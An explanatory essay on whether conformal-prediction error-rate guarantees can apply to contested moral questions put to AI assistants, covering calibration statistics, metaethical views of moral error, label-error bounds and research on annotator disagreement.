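# Can error-rate guarantees apply to contested or value-laden questions?

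## What does an error-rate guarantee promise?

An error-rate guarantee is a mathematical statement that a prediction system will err on no more than a chosen share of cases. The best-known way to get one is conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of candidates and fixes in advance how often the set will contain the recorded answer. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published an early form in 1998. Researchers have since applied it to image classifiers, medical risk models and language models, largely because it works with any model without changing it.

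Suppose one user asks an AI assistant for the capital of Australia, and another asks whether it is wrong to move a parent with dementia into a care home against her wishes. An atlas settles the first question, so a developer can measure how often the assistant errs on questions of that kind by checking its responses against the correct answers. The second question is contested, meaning that informed people persistently disagree about it, as they do about many questions that depend on values, disputed facts or the meaning of a term. Annotators will still supply a label for the care-home question if asked, and the developer can then calculate the guarantee exactly as for capitals. Whether the result means anything comparable depends on what the calculation uses.

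### From a score to a prediction set

The version in widest use is split conformal prediction, which Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2002. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give it as a short recipe, which for a question-answering system comes to this:

1. Take a trained model and choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when answer y fits question x badly according to the model's output. For multiple-choice questions a common choice is one minus the probability that the model assigns to y.
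2. Collect a calibration set: n questions with labels, none of which the model saw in training. Compute the score of each labelled answer.
3. Pick the error limit α, the error rate one is willing to tolerate. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. That score is the threshold.
4. For a new question, return every candidate answer whose score is no higher than the threshold. This is the prediction set, written C(X).

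The guarantee is then

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is the new question and Y is its label. The probability on the left is the coverage.

With 99 calibration items and α = 0.1, the rank is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest nonconformity score. Say that score is 0.82. A candidate answer then enters the set whenever the model gives it a probability of at least 0.18. If the model puts 0.95 on Canberra, the set for the first question contains Canberra alone. If it puts 0.70 on "permissible", 0.24 on "wrong" and 0.06 on "no general answer" for the care home, the set contains the first two. (These probabilities are invented, but the procedure would handle real ones in the same way.)

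Very small calibration sets give nothing useful. With eight items and α = 0.1, the formula gives a rank of nine, but there are only eight scores, so the only safe option is to return every candidate answer to every question.

### Why exchangeability is enough

The inequality rests on one assumption about the data, that the cases are exchangeable. This means that every reordering of them has the same joint probability, so a case's position carries no information. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent, because a name cannot be drawn twice. Independent draws from one fixed population, which statisticians call "i.i.d.", are also exchangeable.

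The new question's score can't be computed because its label is unknown, but the argument needs only the probability of where that score would rank among the 99 calibration scores. If all 100 items are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. The prediction set misses the label only when the new score exceeds the 90th smallest calibration score, which puts it among the 10 largest of the 100. The chance of a miss is therefore 10%.

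It also shows why the calibration items must be new to the model. A model fits its training data more closely than new data, so if the calibration items came from the training data, their scores would be too low, and a fresh item would land in the top ranks more often than one time in ten.

In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove the general result that coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Ties can raise coverage above this upper bound. With 99 calibration items and α = 0.1, the bounds are 90% and 91%. Coverage in the worked example is exactly 90% because 0.9 × 100 is a whole number. With one more calibration item, the rank becomes 91 out of 101, which gives coverage of about 90.1%.

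The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model. A bad model gets the same coverage as a good one but produces larger sets. Angelopoulos and Bates take the extreme case of a score that is pure random noise. The sets still cover at the promised rate, but they are useless, because each is a random sample of the possible answers large enough to contain the label nine times in ten. Coverage alone is therefore easy to achieve. A system could meet a 90% guarantee without a model by returning every candidate answer on nine questions in ten, chosen at random, and nothing on the rest.

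The 90% also describes the procedure's performance over a stream of questions, not on the care-home question in particular. If a tenth of those questions were moral ones, the sets could miss the label on every one of them and still include it 90% of the time overall.

### When a miss is too crude

Some labels have several parts, and an answer may include only some of them. Suppose annotators have marked five considerations as relevant to the care-home question, among them the parent's safety and what she said she wanted before her illness, and the assistant's answer mentions four. The answer is missing one fifth of the label. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to graded errors like this. Risk control means choosing a setting so that the expected value of a stated loss stays below a limit.

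The setting is a single dial, λ, and a higher value makes the output more cautious, for instance by admitting more considerations to the list. The loss must be bounded, with some maximum B, and monotone: turning the dial up may never increase it. The share of relevant considerations that the answer omits meets both conditions. Write R(λ) for the average loss on the n calibration items at setting λ. The rule is to use the smallest λ for which

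n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term assigns the unseen case the largest possible loss. With 99 items, a loss between 0 and 1 and α = 0.1, the inequality allows a total calibration loss of at most 9. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, at most nine items can be misses, which again puts the threshold at the 90th smallest score. Split conformal prediction is thus the special case of risk control in which the loss is either 0 or 1.

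The proof compares the actual rule with a hypothetical one that also includes the new case when choosing the setting. The hypothetical rule picks the lowest setting at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α. By exchangeability, the new case's expected loss at that setting equals the expected average, so it is also at most α. The actual rule counts the new case's loss as the worst possible, so it always picks a setting at least as cautious. Since more caution never raises the loss, the expected loss under the actual rule is at most α too.

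Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of gut polyps, using 1,000 images for calibration and a 10% limit on the expected share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%. On a collection of everyday photographs, with 4,000 images for calibration, the average share of objects missed was 9.96%. Both averages were just under the limit, so the rule was only slightly stricter than it needed to be.

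That proof depends on monotonicity, which losses for an assistant's answers can easily lack. A longer list of considerations omits fewer relevant ones but includes more irrelevant or insulting ones, so a loss that counts both can rise or fall as the dial turns. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a non-monotone loss whose expected value under the rule comes as close to the maximum B as one likes, whatever the limit α. They fix this by replacing the loss at each setting with the worst value it takes at that setting or any more cautious one. This restores the guarantee but helps only if the original loss was nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead uses algorithmic stability, roughly the degree to which the outcome stays the same when the calibration data change by one item. Monotone losses are perfectly stable in the required sense, so the 2022 theorem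 follows as a special case.

### One calibration set, or the average of many

Both guarantees so far are averages over the random choice of both the new question and the calibration set. In practice, a developer calibrates once, then deploys the system with the resulting threshold for all users.

The long-run coverage that a single calibration set delivers has an exactly known distribution. For 99 independent draws without ties at α = 0.1, it is Beta(90, 10), which is roughly bell-shaped with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets of that size give coverage below 90%. The theorem still holds because it guarantees the average across calibration sets, and the other 54% bring that average up to 90%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) raises the same problem for calibration sets of 100,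 where average coverage is between 90% and 90.99% but a considerable proportion of individual predictors fall short. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) goes further and questions whether the average guarantee has any clinical relevance, since an unlucky draw can leave a particular deployment with poor coverage. More data reduces the problem. Angelopoulos and Bates put typical coverage between 88% and 92% for 1,000 calibration items, a set size they consider sufficient for most purposes.

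A stronger promise is available for those who want it. Let δ be the failure probability, the tolerated chance that calibration fails to deliver the error limit. The requirement becomes

P(coverage given this calibration set ≥ 1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ.

Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, traces this form to the "tolerance regions" that Samuel Wilks developed in 1941, half a century before conformal prediction. It requires only a stricter threshold. For 99 items with α and δ both at 10%, Hulsman's formula sets the threshold at the 94th smallest score instead of the 90th, which raises average coverage to 94% and makes the prediction sets larger. Risk control has the same two versions, one that bounds the average loss and one that holds with probability 1 − δ over calibration sets.

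Exchangeability is no longer enough here; the data must be i.i.d. For example, if we shuffle a fixed stack of 100 labelled questions, calibrate on the first 99 and test on the last, the questions are exchangeable and the average guarantee holds. But because the stack is fixed, the first 99 determine which question is left and whether the prediction set will contain its label, so coverage given the calibration set is either 100% or zero.

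A claim that a system "errs at most 10% of the time" could mean either promise. The difference matters for a developer with a few hundred labelled moral questions, and readers of the claim would usually assume the version with δ.

### What "distribution-free" leaves to the user

Statisticians call these guarantees distribution-free, a term that is easy to read too much into. It means that the user doesn't need a correct model or any knowledge of the data's distribution, such as how often each answer occurs or whether the noise has a convenient shape. The guarantees also hold at any sample size, not only in the limit of infinite data. This is a substantial advantage when working with a language model whose inner workings are hard to analyze.

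The guarantee still requires exchangeability. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that four of five kidney-disease models met a 90% coverage target on test data from the original source, but coverage for all five was between 20% and 25% on a different cohort of patients. The standard theorem also requires the error limit, α, to be chosen before anyone looks at the data. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) likens choosing it afterwards to p-hacking, the practice of rerunning an analysis until a significant result appears.

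Somebody must also define the loss. For a question about a capital city, comparing two strings is almost enough. For three paragraphs of advice about a care home, somebody has to decide which departures from the label count as errors and how much each counts, then find a score that tracks them. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies these two tasks, labelling the correctness of free text and scoring it, as the bottleneck for conformal guarantees on open-ended output. More calibration data would not solve either problem, because neither is statistical.

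The proof assumes nothing about the labels Y except that the pairs (X, Y) are exchangeable. If a developer labels a few thousand yes-or-no moral questions by tossing a coin for each, the pairs are exchangeable, so at least 90% of the prediction sets will contain the result of the toss. Because no model can predict the tosses, the sets must contain at least 1.8 of the two possible answers on average. If instead all the annotators belong to one political party and answer in line with its platform, a competent model will learn the pattern and the sets will shrink to a single answer, and the guarantee will still hold. Small sets are evidence that the labels were predictable, but they don't show whether the annotators judged well or only answered alike.

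Real labels usually come from people, and often the majority vote of several people is recorded as the answer. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, point out that calibrating on such votes gives a guarantee about the votes. They add that a guarantee about the true distribution of labels is out of reach, because nobody ever observes a label drawn from it. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) makes the same point about astronomy, where few would doubt that a galaxy has a definite shape. The gap between label and truth hardly matters for the capital of Australia, because anyone can check the label against an atlas. The care home example has no comparable reference, but the theorem still holds, because Y is whatever the labelling process produced, whether or not it is true.

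## In what sense can an answer to a contested question be wrong?

A label can be wrong only if the question has a true answer. The question "What is the capital of Australia?" plainly has one. Whether the care home question has one depends partly on why informed people disagree about it, and they can disagree for quite different reasons.

### Why people disagree

Some contested questions have a correct answer that nobody yet knows. Two geriatricians may disagree about whether people with dementia live longer, on average, in care homes or in their own homes with paid help. Researchers can't randomly assign people to care homes, so the evidence stays poor and the dispute may last decades. A label on this question can still be false, in the same way that "Sydney" is false as the capital of Australia.

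Other disagreements come from an ambiguous question. A brother thinks the care home is the cheaper option and his sister thinks it isn't, because he is counting what the family pays and she is counting what the state pays. Both may be right. The dispute ends once someone asks "cheaper for whom?" If ten annotators vote before anyone asks that, the tally mostly shows how many of them read the question the way the brother did.

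Some disputes continue after that kind of clarification. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) describes terms, among them "art", "democracy" and "social justice", whose proper use people still dispute after noticing that they use them differently. Suppose a state gives every citizen an equal chance of political office and draws most of them into running public affairs, but has no competing parties. Is it democratic? One side thinks democracy is mainly the majority's power to choose and remove governments, another that it is mainly equal access to office, and a third that it is mainly active participation. Pointing out the difference doesn't settle the dispute, because each side believes its own use is the proper one.

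On Gallie's account, such a term has to express approval of an achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently in importance, and it must be able to change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict. The term's users also have to know that others contest their use. Gallie saw that a merely confused term could meet all these conditions, so he added two more. The rival uses must descend from an example whose authority everyone accepts, and it must be plausible that competition between these uses keeps the example's achievement alive or develops it.

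Gallie illustrated this with an imaginary sport, something like skittles, that has no points or judges. Some teams bowl for speed and others for direction, and each team's supporters call it "the champions". The supporters are arguing about the same thing, because every team learned the game from the same admired predecessors and claims to play it as they did. For democracy, the shared example is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Gallie conceded that none of his real cases fits the conditions perfectly, and he left open whether competition over "democracy" improves it or just worsens conflict. It is therefore hard in practice to tell a contested term from a confused one.

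Gallie thought that no general principle could decide which use of a contested term like "democracy" is best. But he also thought that an argument for one use can have a force that even people it doesn't persuade can recognize, and that it can give someone who is wavering good reason to change sides. An answer about democracy can therefore be badly supported, even though nobody has a procedure for finding the one correct label.

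Finally, people may agree about the facts and what the words mean but still differ over values. The brother and sister may accept the same prognosis for their mother and mean the same things by "safe" and "against her wishes", yet more evidence won't change either one's mind, because he cares more about their mother's safety and she cares more about what their mother wants.

Real questions mix these. The care-home question includes an unknown fact (would she live longer?), an ambiguity (her wishes now, or before the illness?), probably a contested term such as "dignity", and a conflict of values. Rewriting the question removes the ambiguity, and research may one day settle the fact. Philosophers disagree about whether an answer to the conflict of values can be wrong.

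### What moral error consists of

Metaethics studies what moral judgments are and what, if anything, makes them true. Moral realists believe that there are objective moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains "objective" with the example of a diamond. The diamond is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, so everyone could be wrong about it. But if it is worth $1,000, that depends on us, because it would be worth more if we all thought it was. For a realist, the wrongness of moving the mother doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, so the annotators, the developer and any ethicist the developer hired could all be mistaken about it. The entry adds that this independence makes it harder to combine a belief in objective moral facts with confidence that we can discover them.

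Relativists believe that a moral claim is true or false only relative to some person or group. "It is wrong to move her" could be true by the standards of one community and false by those of another. On this view, people can still make mistakes, for instance by misjudging what their own standards require or by getting the facts of the case wrong, but not by failing to share someone else's standards.

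Error theorists think that moral judgments are meant to be true but never are. On their view, people who call stealing wrong ascribe to it a property that nothing has, so the claim is untrue, much as an atheist thinks that claims about God's wishes are untrue. J. L. Mackie, who defended this view in 1977, argued for it partly on the grounds that moral views vary enormously and moral disputes are unusually stubborn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, Mackie thought that differing ways of life explain this better than unequal access to moral facts does. On his account, people in a monogamous society approve of monogamy because they live that way, not the other way round. The argument works only if this explanation is better than its rivals. A realist can reply that self-interest and false factual beliefs would also produce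 stubborn disagreement about real moral facts.

Constructivists hold that moral truths exist but depend on some procedure of reasoning or agreement, so an answer is wrong if it differs from what the procedure would yield. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) covers several versions, which disagree about the procedure and therefore about what counts as an error. Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity in every person, and that a Mafioso's way of life is therefore incoherent whatever he feels about it. For Thomas Scanlon, an act is wrong if it would be prohibited by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Sharon Street ties moral truth to each person's values, and accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula who valued torture would have reason to torture people.

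Street's version still allows for mistakes, and Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, distinguishes two kinds. A creature that values survival makes the first kind if it eats a plant it doesn't know is poisonous. A person makes the second kind by holding a value that fails scrutiny from the standpoint of their other values. Greif doubts that the theory can identify mistakes of the second kind. Suppose Joe values both smoking and a long life. If he starts from long life, he should give up smoking, but if he starts from smoking, he should give up on long life. Street would have him start from whichever he values more strongly. Greif objects that this rule doesn't follow from the concept of valuing, Street's only possible source for it, because someone who starts from the weaker value is still valuing, if badly.

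### Whether expressivists can doubt themselves

Expressivists hold that moral language expresses attitudes. In A. J. Ayer's early version, a person who calls stealing wrong is in effect saying "Stealing!!" in a disapproving tone, which is neither true nor false. But people do call moral claims true and false, and they worry about getting them wrong. With quasi-realism, Simon Blackburn tries to justify this way of talking without positing the kind of moral facts that realists believe in. His first step is to treat "it is true that stealing is wrong" as expressing the same disapproval as "stealing is wrong".

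Self-doubt is harder to explain. If my judgment is an attitude, what am I worried about when I think it may be mistaken? Blackburn answered that I admire certain qualities, such as being informed, sensitive, imaginative and coherent, and know I may lack them. Doubting my view about care homes means suspecting that I would give it up if I improved in those respects.

*Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (Egan, 2007) argues that Blackburn's explanation of error fails for fundamental errors, which are beliefs that are stable but mistaken. A belief is stable if it would survive every change that its holder would regard as an improvement. The consistent Caligula seems to have made a fundamental error, because nothing he would count as an improvement would turn him against torture. But Egan argues that, on Blackburn's account, I can't make one myself. My belief is mistaken only if some improvement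 would lead me to abandon it, and if the belief is stable, none would. I can therefore know in advance that I am immune to an error that other people can make, although Blackburn had called exempting oneself from error "unpardonably smug".

Blackburn replied in 2009 that Egan had confused changes that are improvements with changes that I would recognize as improvements. A belief of mine could survive every change I would recognize as an improvement and still be overturned by one that really is an improvement, so I can admit that I might be fundamentally wrong.

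The reply exposes a real slip in Egan's argument, but critics thought it left the main difficulty in place. Sebastian Köhler objected in 2015 that Blackburn had not described the state of mind a person expresses by saying "this belief of mine is stable, and it might be mistaken", which an expressivist has to do. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, agrees that the reply is incomplete but thinks an expressivist can meet the challenge, because Egan's argument equivocates between what could change a person's mind and what would. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, agrees with Egan's main point that, if expressivism is true, nobody can coherently believe that they might be fundamentally mistaken. Bex-Priestley doesn't consider this a defect and sees it as a defence against unhealthy moral scepticism.

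The dispute has limited bearing on labels because it concerns beliefs that would survive every improvement their holder could endorse. Few of the quick verdicts annotators give on a care home would survive that. Quasi-realists on either side can agree that many of these verdicts are mistaken in the ordinary way.

### Disagreement without fault

When annotators disagree about a question, a majority-vote label treats the minority as wrong. Some philosophers think neither side has to be wrong. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. One of his examples is two people who disagree about whether Matisse is better than Picasso, though both know the two painters' work well.

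A short proof seems to rule out faultless disagreement, in which A believes p, B believes not-p, and neither has made a mistake. If p is true, B believes something untrue, and if p is not true, A does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake. Defenders of faultless disagreement have to reject a step of this proof, while anyone who accepts it has to explain why such cases look faultless.

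Realists accept the proof, but some soften its conclusion by allowing that both people may have weighed all the evidence properly even though one of them ended up with a false belief. Kölbel finds this puzzling. If the method was flawless, how did it lead to a falsehood, and if the evidence was too thin, shouldn't both have withheld judgment? But *Faultless Moral Disagreement* defends this option for morality, arguing that realists can accommodate such cases if "faultless" describes how people reached their beliefs.

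Another response is that the two people don't really disagree, because each is only reporting a preference. MacFarlane's *Relativism and Disagreement* (2006) considers this view, known as contextualism, for claims about what is delicious, funny or likely. If "apples are delicious" means that apples taste good to the speaker, then two people who argue about apples don't contradict each other, just as two people don't if one says "My name is John" and the other says "My name is not John". Contextualists can reply that people in a conversation are negotiating a shared standard. MacFarlane objects that people can disagree without being in the same conversation, as he does with his ten-year-old self, who thought fish sticks were delicious.

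Annotators are usually in the same position, since they label alone and never meet. If contextualism were right about morality, a vote among them would combine answers to different questions, as in the dispute over costs.

MacFarlane's relativist explains the disagreement by saying that both people judge the same proposition, which is true relative to one standard and false relative to another. MacFarlane shows that this isn't enough for disagreement. If one person accepts "Joe is sitting" at 2 p.m. and another rejects it at 3 p.m., they take opposite attitudes to the same time-neutral proposition but don't disagree. His working test for disagreement therefore adds the condition that the acceptance and the rejection cannot both be accurate, which is awkward for a relativist who wants both people to be right. Kölbel still supports a form of relativism. *Relativism, Faultlessness and Parity*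 raises a related worry that a relativist committed to one answer may be unable to see the opposite answer as on a par with it.

The intuition that nobody is at fault in a disagreement is strongest for matters of taste, as Kölbel notes, and much weaker for questions about torture. Most moral questions that people ask an assistant probably fall in between.

John Rawls's explanation of lasting disagreement does not depend on settling any of this. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he listed what he called the burdens of judgment, the reasons people who reason carefully and in good faith can still reach different conclusions. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People may agree about which considerations matter but weigh them differently. Moral and political concepts are vague in hard cases, and people's whole experience of life shapes how they weigh values. There are often strong considerations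 of different kinds on both sides.

The question may still have a correct answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls makes no claim in his political theory about which moral view is correct. But his list weakens Mackie's argument, because it shows how careful people could disagree for generations about a question that has an answer. It also means that a dissenting annotator was not necessarily careless.

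### From label error to true error

Suppose each question has one true answer. A system gives a single answer to each question, and its developer can show that these answers differ from the labels on only 5% of the questions. How often are the system's answers false?

If the answer matches the label and the label is true, the answer is true. A wrong answer therefore requires either that the answer differs from the label or that the label is wrong, which gives an upper bound:

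P(answer wrong) ≤ P(answer differs from label) + P(label wrong).

For the lower bound, consider the questions with wrong labels. Wherever the system repeats a wrong label, its answer is wrong too. It can escape the error only by differing from the label, so

P(answer wrong) ≥ P(label wrong) − P(answer differs from label).

Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels (20%) are wrong, and the system's answer differs from the label on 50 questions. In the best case, all 50 have wrong labels and the system answers them correctly, which leaves 150 errors. In the worst case, all 50 have correct labels, which makes 250 errors. The true error rate is therefore between 15% and 25%. If the questions are yes-or-no and the system's disagreements with the labels are independent of which labels are wrong, the rate is 23%.

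A stricter error limit narrows this range toward 20% rather than zero. At a limit of 1%, the true error rate would be between 19% and 21%. A system that always gave the true answer would differ from the label on 200 questions in 1,000, so it would fail the 5% limit.

For prediction sets, only the upper bound applies in this form, because a set that contains a wrong label can also contain the true answer. With the same figures, the sets contain the truth at least 75% of the time and possibly always.

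The 5% comes from calibration, but a developer can't estimate the 20% label error rate from the questions and labels alone. The same annotators could give the same labels to the same questions in a world where every label is true and in a world where a fifth are false. The developer would have identical data in both worlds, so any formula would give the same estimate of label error in both and be wrong in at least one.

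Asking more annotators doesn't guarantee a correct label. If ten people split seven to three on a yes-or-no question, at least three are wrong, but the majority's answer may be right or wrong. If all ten agree, they may all be wrong. Statistical models can estimate annotators' accuracy from patterns of agreement, but they rely on assumptions, such as that annotators make mistakes independently and do better than chance. Annotators who grew up with the same moral blind spot don't make mistakes independently, and may not do better than chance.

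The developer needs a sample of questions whose true answers are known from some other source. An atlas supplies those answers for questions about capitals, and later events supply them for some disputed facts. For moral questions, the developer would need an independent way of knowing moral truths, and anyone who had one would already have used it to write the labels.

### What is left for a guarantee to be about

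If moral realism is true, the developer's system has a true moral error rate, and the guarantee implies that this rate is within 5 percentage points of the label error, which is unknown. A developer who estimates the label error at 20% is making a substantive claim about morality that calibration does not support. The same holds for Korsgaard's and Scanlon's constructivism, because the annotators have not carried out the reasoning that determines moral truth on those views.

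Under relativism, the guarantee has a more definite meaning, provided that the developer names the group whose standards apply. If the labels come from members of that group, a label is wrong only when they misjudge the case or misapply their own standards, which may be rare. Far more of the labels may be wrong by another group's standards, so one system with one calibration set can have different true error rates for different groups. On Street's view, the relevant standards are each individual's own. A developer could at least catch some errors by giving annotators more facts, pointing out conflicts with their other answers and letting them revise. A label that an annotator then withdraws was probably a mistake by that person's own standards, but a label that the annotator keeps isn't certain to be right.

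A quasi-realist can also use the two bounds, because quasi-realists can say that a label is wrong. But saying that a fifth of the labels are wrong means taking a moral position on those questions, so two quasi-realists who disagree about care homes will arrive at different figures. For an error theorist, every label that calls an act wrong is untrue. Label error is then 100%, and a system that matches such labels 95% of the time has a true error rate of at least 95%. On Ayer's view, there is no true error rate to bound.

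All of these philosophers can accept that particular people gave particular labels, and that a system will match those labels at a stated rate. An atheist can accept a guarantee that a system will give the catechism's answer to 95% of questions about God, and an error theorist can likewise accept that an assistant will agree with a given panel about care homes 95% of the time.

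## What does disagreement between annotators reveal?

Suppose ten annotators answer the care-home question and seven say that moving the mother is permissible. A majority vote labels the question "permissible", and the calibration set looks the same as if all ten had agreed. The vote has removed a mistake if the other three misread the question, but if they understood it and give more weight to the mother's wishes, it has removed the evidence that the question is contested.

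### From noise to information

Dataset builders long treated disagreement as measurement error. A statistical model that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 still underlies much of this work. It assumes that every item has one true label, which nobody observes, and that each annotator has their own pattern of mistakes. The model estimates the labels and the mistakes together. Annotators who usually agree with the others get more weight, and the weighted votes give a probability for each possible label.

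In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against the assumption that each item has a single true label. They listed seven "myths" of annotation, including the beliefs that disagreement is a sign of bad work and that more detailed instructions will eliminate it. In their work on medical texts, disagreement often indicated that a sentence was unclear. In 2022, Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" to distinguish plausible differences between annotators from errors.

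The practice of keeping and using annotators' separate judgments is now called perspectivism. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2023), Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile distinguish weak from strong perspectivism. Weak perspectivists collect several labels for each item but merge them into one before training a model. Strong perspectivists keep the labels separate through training and evaluation. A developer who asks ten people about the care home and then calibrates on their vote is at most a weak perspectivist.

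Some researchers still take the older view, and the choice between the two views can reverse what a result means. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) tested three language models on whether a text expresses moral concerns such as care or loyalty. They used a variant of Dawid and Skene's model to estimate the true labels from more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people. The language models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators. On average, they missed 19% of the moral content present according to the estimated labels, while people missed 53%.

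Skorski and Landowska conclude that people overlook moral content. But if there is no single fact about whether a tweet expresses loyalty, we can conclude from the same numbers only that the models apply the label more readily than most people do. An independent expert reviewed a selection of texts in which the models had found more moral content than people had, and mostly agreed with the models. The expert's judgments give Skorski and Landowska's conclusion some support, although a perspectivist would count them as one more annotator's opinion.

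### Telling mistakes from differences

Annotators can disagree because one of them was careless or because they hold different values, but much disagreement has other causes. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where the annotator lacks the context to know what a speaker meant, from vagueness, where the concept is poorly defined. More context helps with ambiguity, and a clearer definition helps with vagueness.

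The cause of a disagreement is often hard to identify. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which four people scored pairs of questions from −5 to 5 according to how closely one paraphrases the other. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", the scores were −3, −1, 4 and 5. All four may have read the questions carefully and disagreed about how far a paraphrase can depart from the original. They may also have used the scale differently. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the four gave 0 to most pairs that didn't contradict each other, even unrelated ones, while two others rarely used 0.

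Asking the same person the same question twice can reveal careless labels. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues used this idea in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), which estimates how consistent annotators are with themselves and then compares a system with each annotator's stable opinion. On a task about toxic comments, this lowered a classifier's score from 0.95 to 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5. Nearly half of the classifier's apparent advantage over guessing came from comparing it with a single merged label.

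Another way to tell mistakes from real disagreement is to ask annotators for their reasons. For a dataset called VariErr NLI, four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each label, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs for 500 items. In a second round, all four judged whether each pair was valid, including their own. If annotators reject their own label in the second round, it was probably a mistake. If the others accept the explanation for a label they didn't choose, the disagreement is probably real. This method works less well for questions about values, because one annotator may understand another's explanation and still think the answer is wrong.

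### How many annotators it takes

Even a perfect method for removing mistakes leaves the problem of small samples. Suppose a share p of the reference population would call the move permissible, and n annotators come from that population at random. The standard error of the observed share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

At a true split of 50/50, the standard error of the observed split is about 22 percentage points with 5 annotators and 5 points with 100. Five annotators will split 4–1 or 5–0 three times in eight, so a question that divides people evenly will often look nearly settled. At a true split of 60/40, a majority vote will favor the minority's answer 32% of the time with 5 annotators and about 2% of the time with 100.

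Few datasets have close to 100 annotators per item. At that rate, a calibration set of 1,000 questions would need 100,000 judgments, and the annotators would still have to be a random sample of the people whose opinions matter. With five annotators per item, a developer can estimate how divided people are across a large batch of questions, but can say little about any single question.

### Predicting who will say what

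A model can represent disagreement in three main ways. It can predict each annotator's label, usually from that person's earlier labels. It can predict the labels of groups, such as people of a certain age or nationality. Or it can directly predict the label distribution, which is the share of annotators who choose each answer.

A label distribution doesn't show who holds which view. A 70/30 split looks the same whether the 30% are a random mixture of annotators or include everyone who has looked after a parent with dementia. Predicting each annotator's label keeps that information, and adding up the predictions gives a label distribution, but this requires past labels from every annotator. Predicting labels by group can cover people who have never labelled anything, but people in the same group often disagree, as Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues showed in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*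 (2023).

In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, the developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for instance how many of twelve seats go to each group. The system fills the seats with annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would label a new item and combines the predictions into a verdict.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the model predicts 80% of the annotators who have never cared for an ill relative would call the move permissible, but only 30% of those who have. With six seats for each group, the average jury is 55% in favour. With three seats for the first group and nine for the second, it is 42.5% in favour, and the usual verdict changes. In a field evaluation, the juries that practitioners put together changed 14% of a classifier's decisions. An ordinary majority vote also depends on the mix of annotators, but that mix is determined by who happened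 to do the labelling.

The most complete comparison of these approaches comes from LeWiDi-2025, the third edition of a contest called Learning With Disagreements. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets. One task was to predict the distribution of labels for each item, and the other was to predict each named annotator's answer. The table compares the best score on each dataset with the score of a constant guess, which repeats the most frequent answer or distribution in the training data. Lower scores are better.

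| Dataset | What annotators judged | Items | Annotators per item | Distribution task: best / constant guess | Individual task: best / constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSC | Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 4 to 6 | 0.746 / 1.170 | 0.156 / 0.239 |
| MultiPICo | Irony, yes or no, in nine languages | 18,778 | 2 to 21, about 5 on average | 0.422 / 0.518 | 0.289 / 0.316 |
| Par | Paraphrase, from −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 0.983 / 3.231 | 0.080 / 0.362 |
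| VariErr NLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 500 | 4 | 0.233 / 0.595 | 0.124 / 0.345 |

For the two datasets with rating scales, the distribution score is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of scale points the predicted opinions would have to move to match the real ones. For the other two datasets, it is based on the Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and observed shares. The individual score is the proportion of labels predicted wrongly or, for rating scales, the average error as a fraction of the scale's length.

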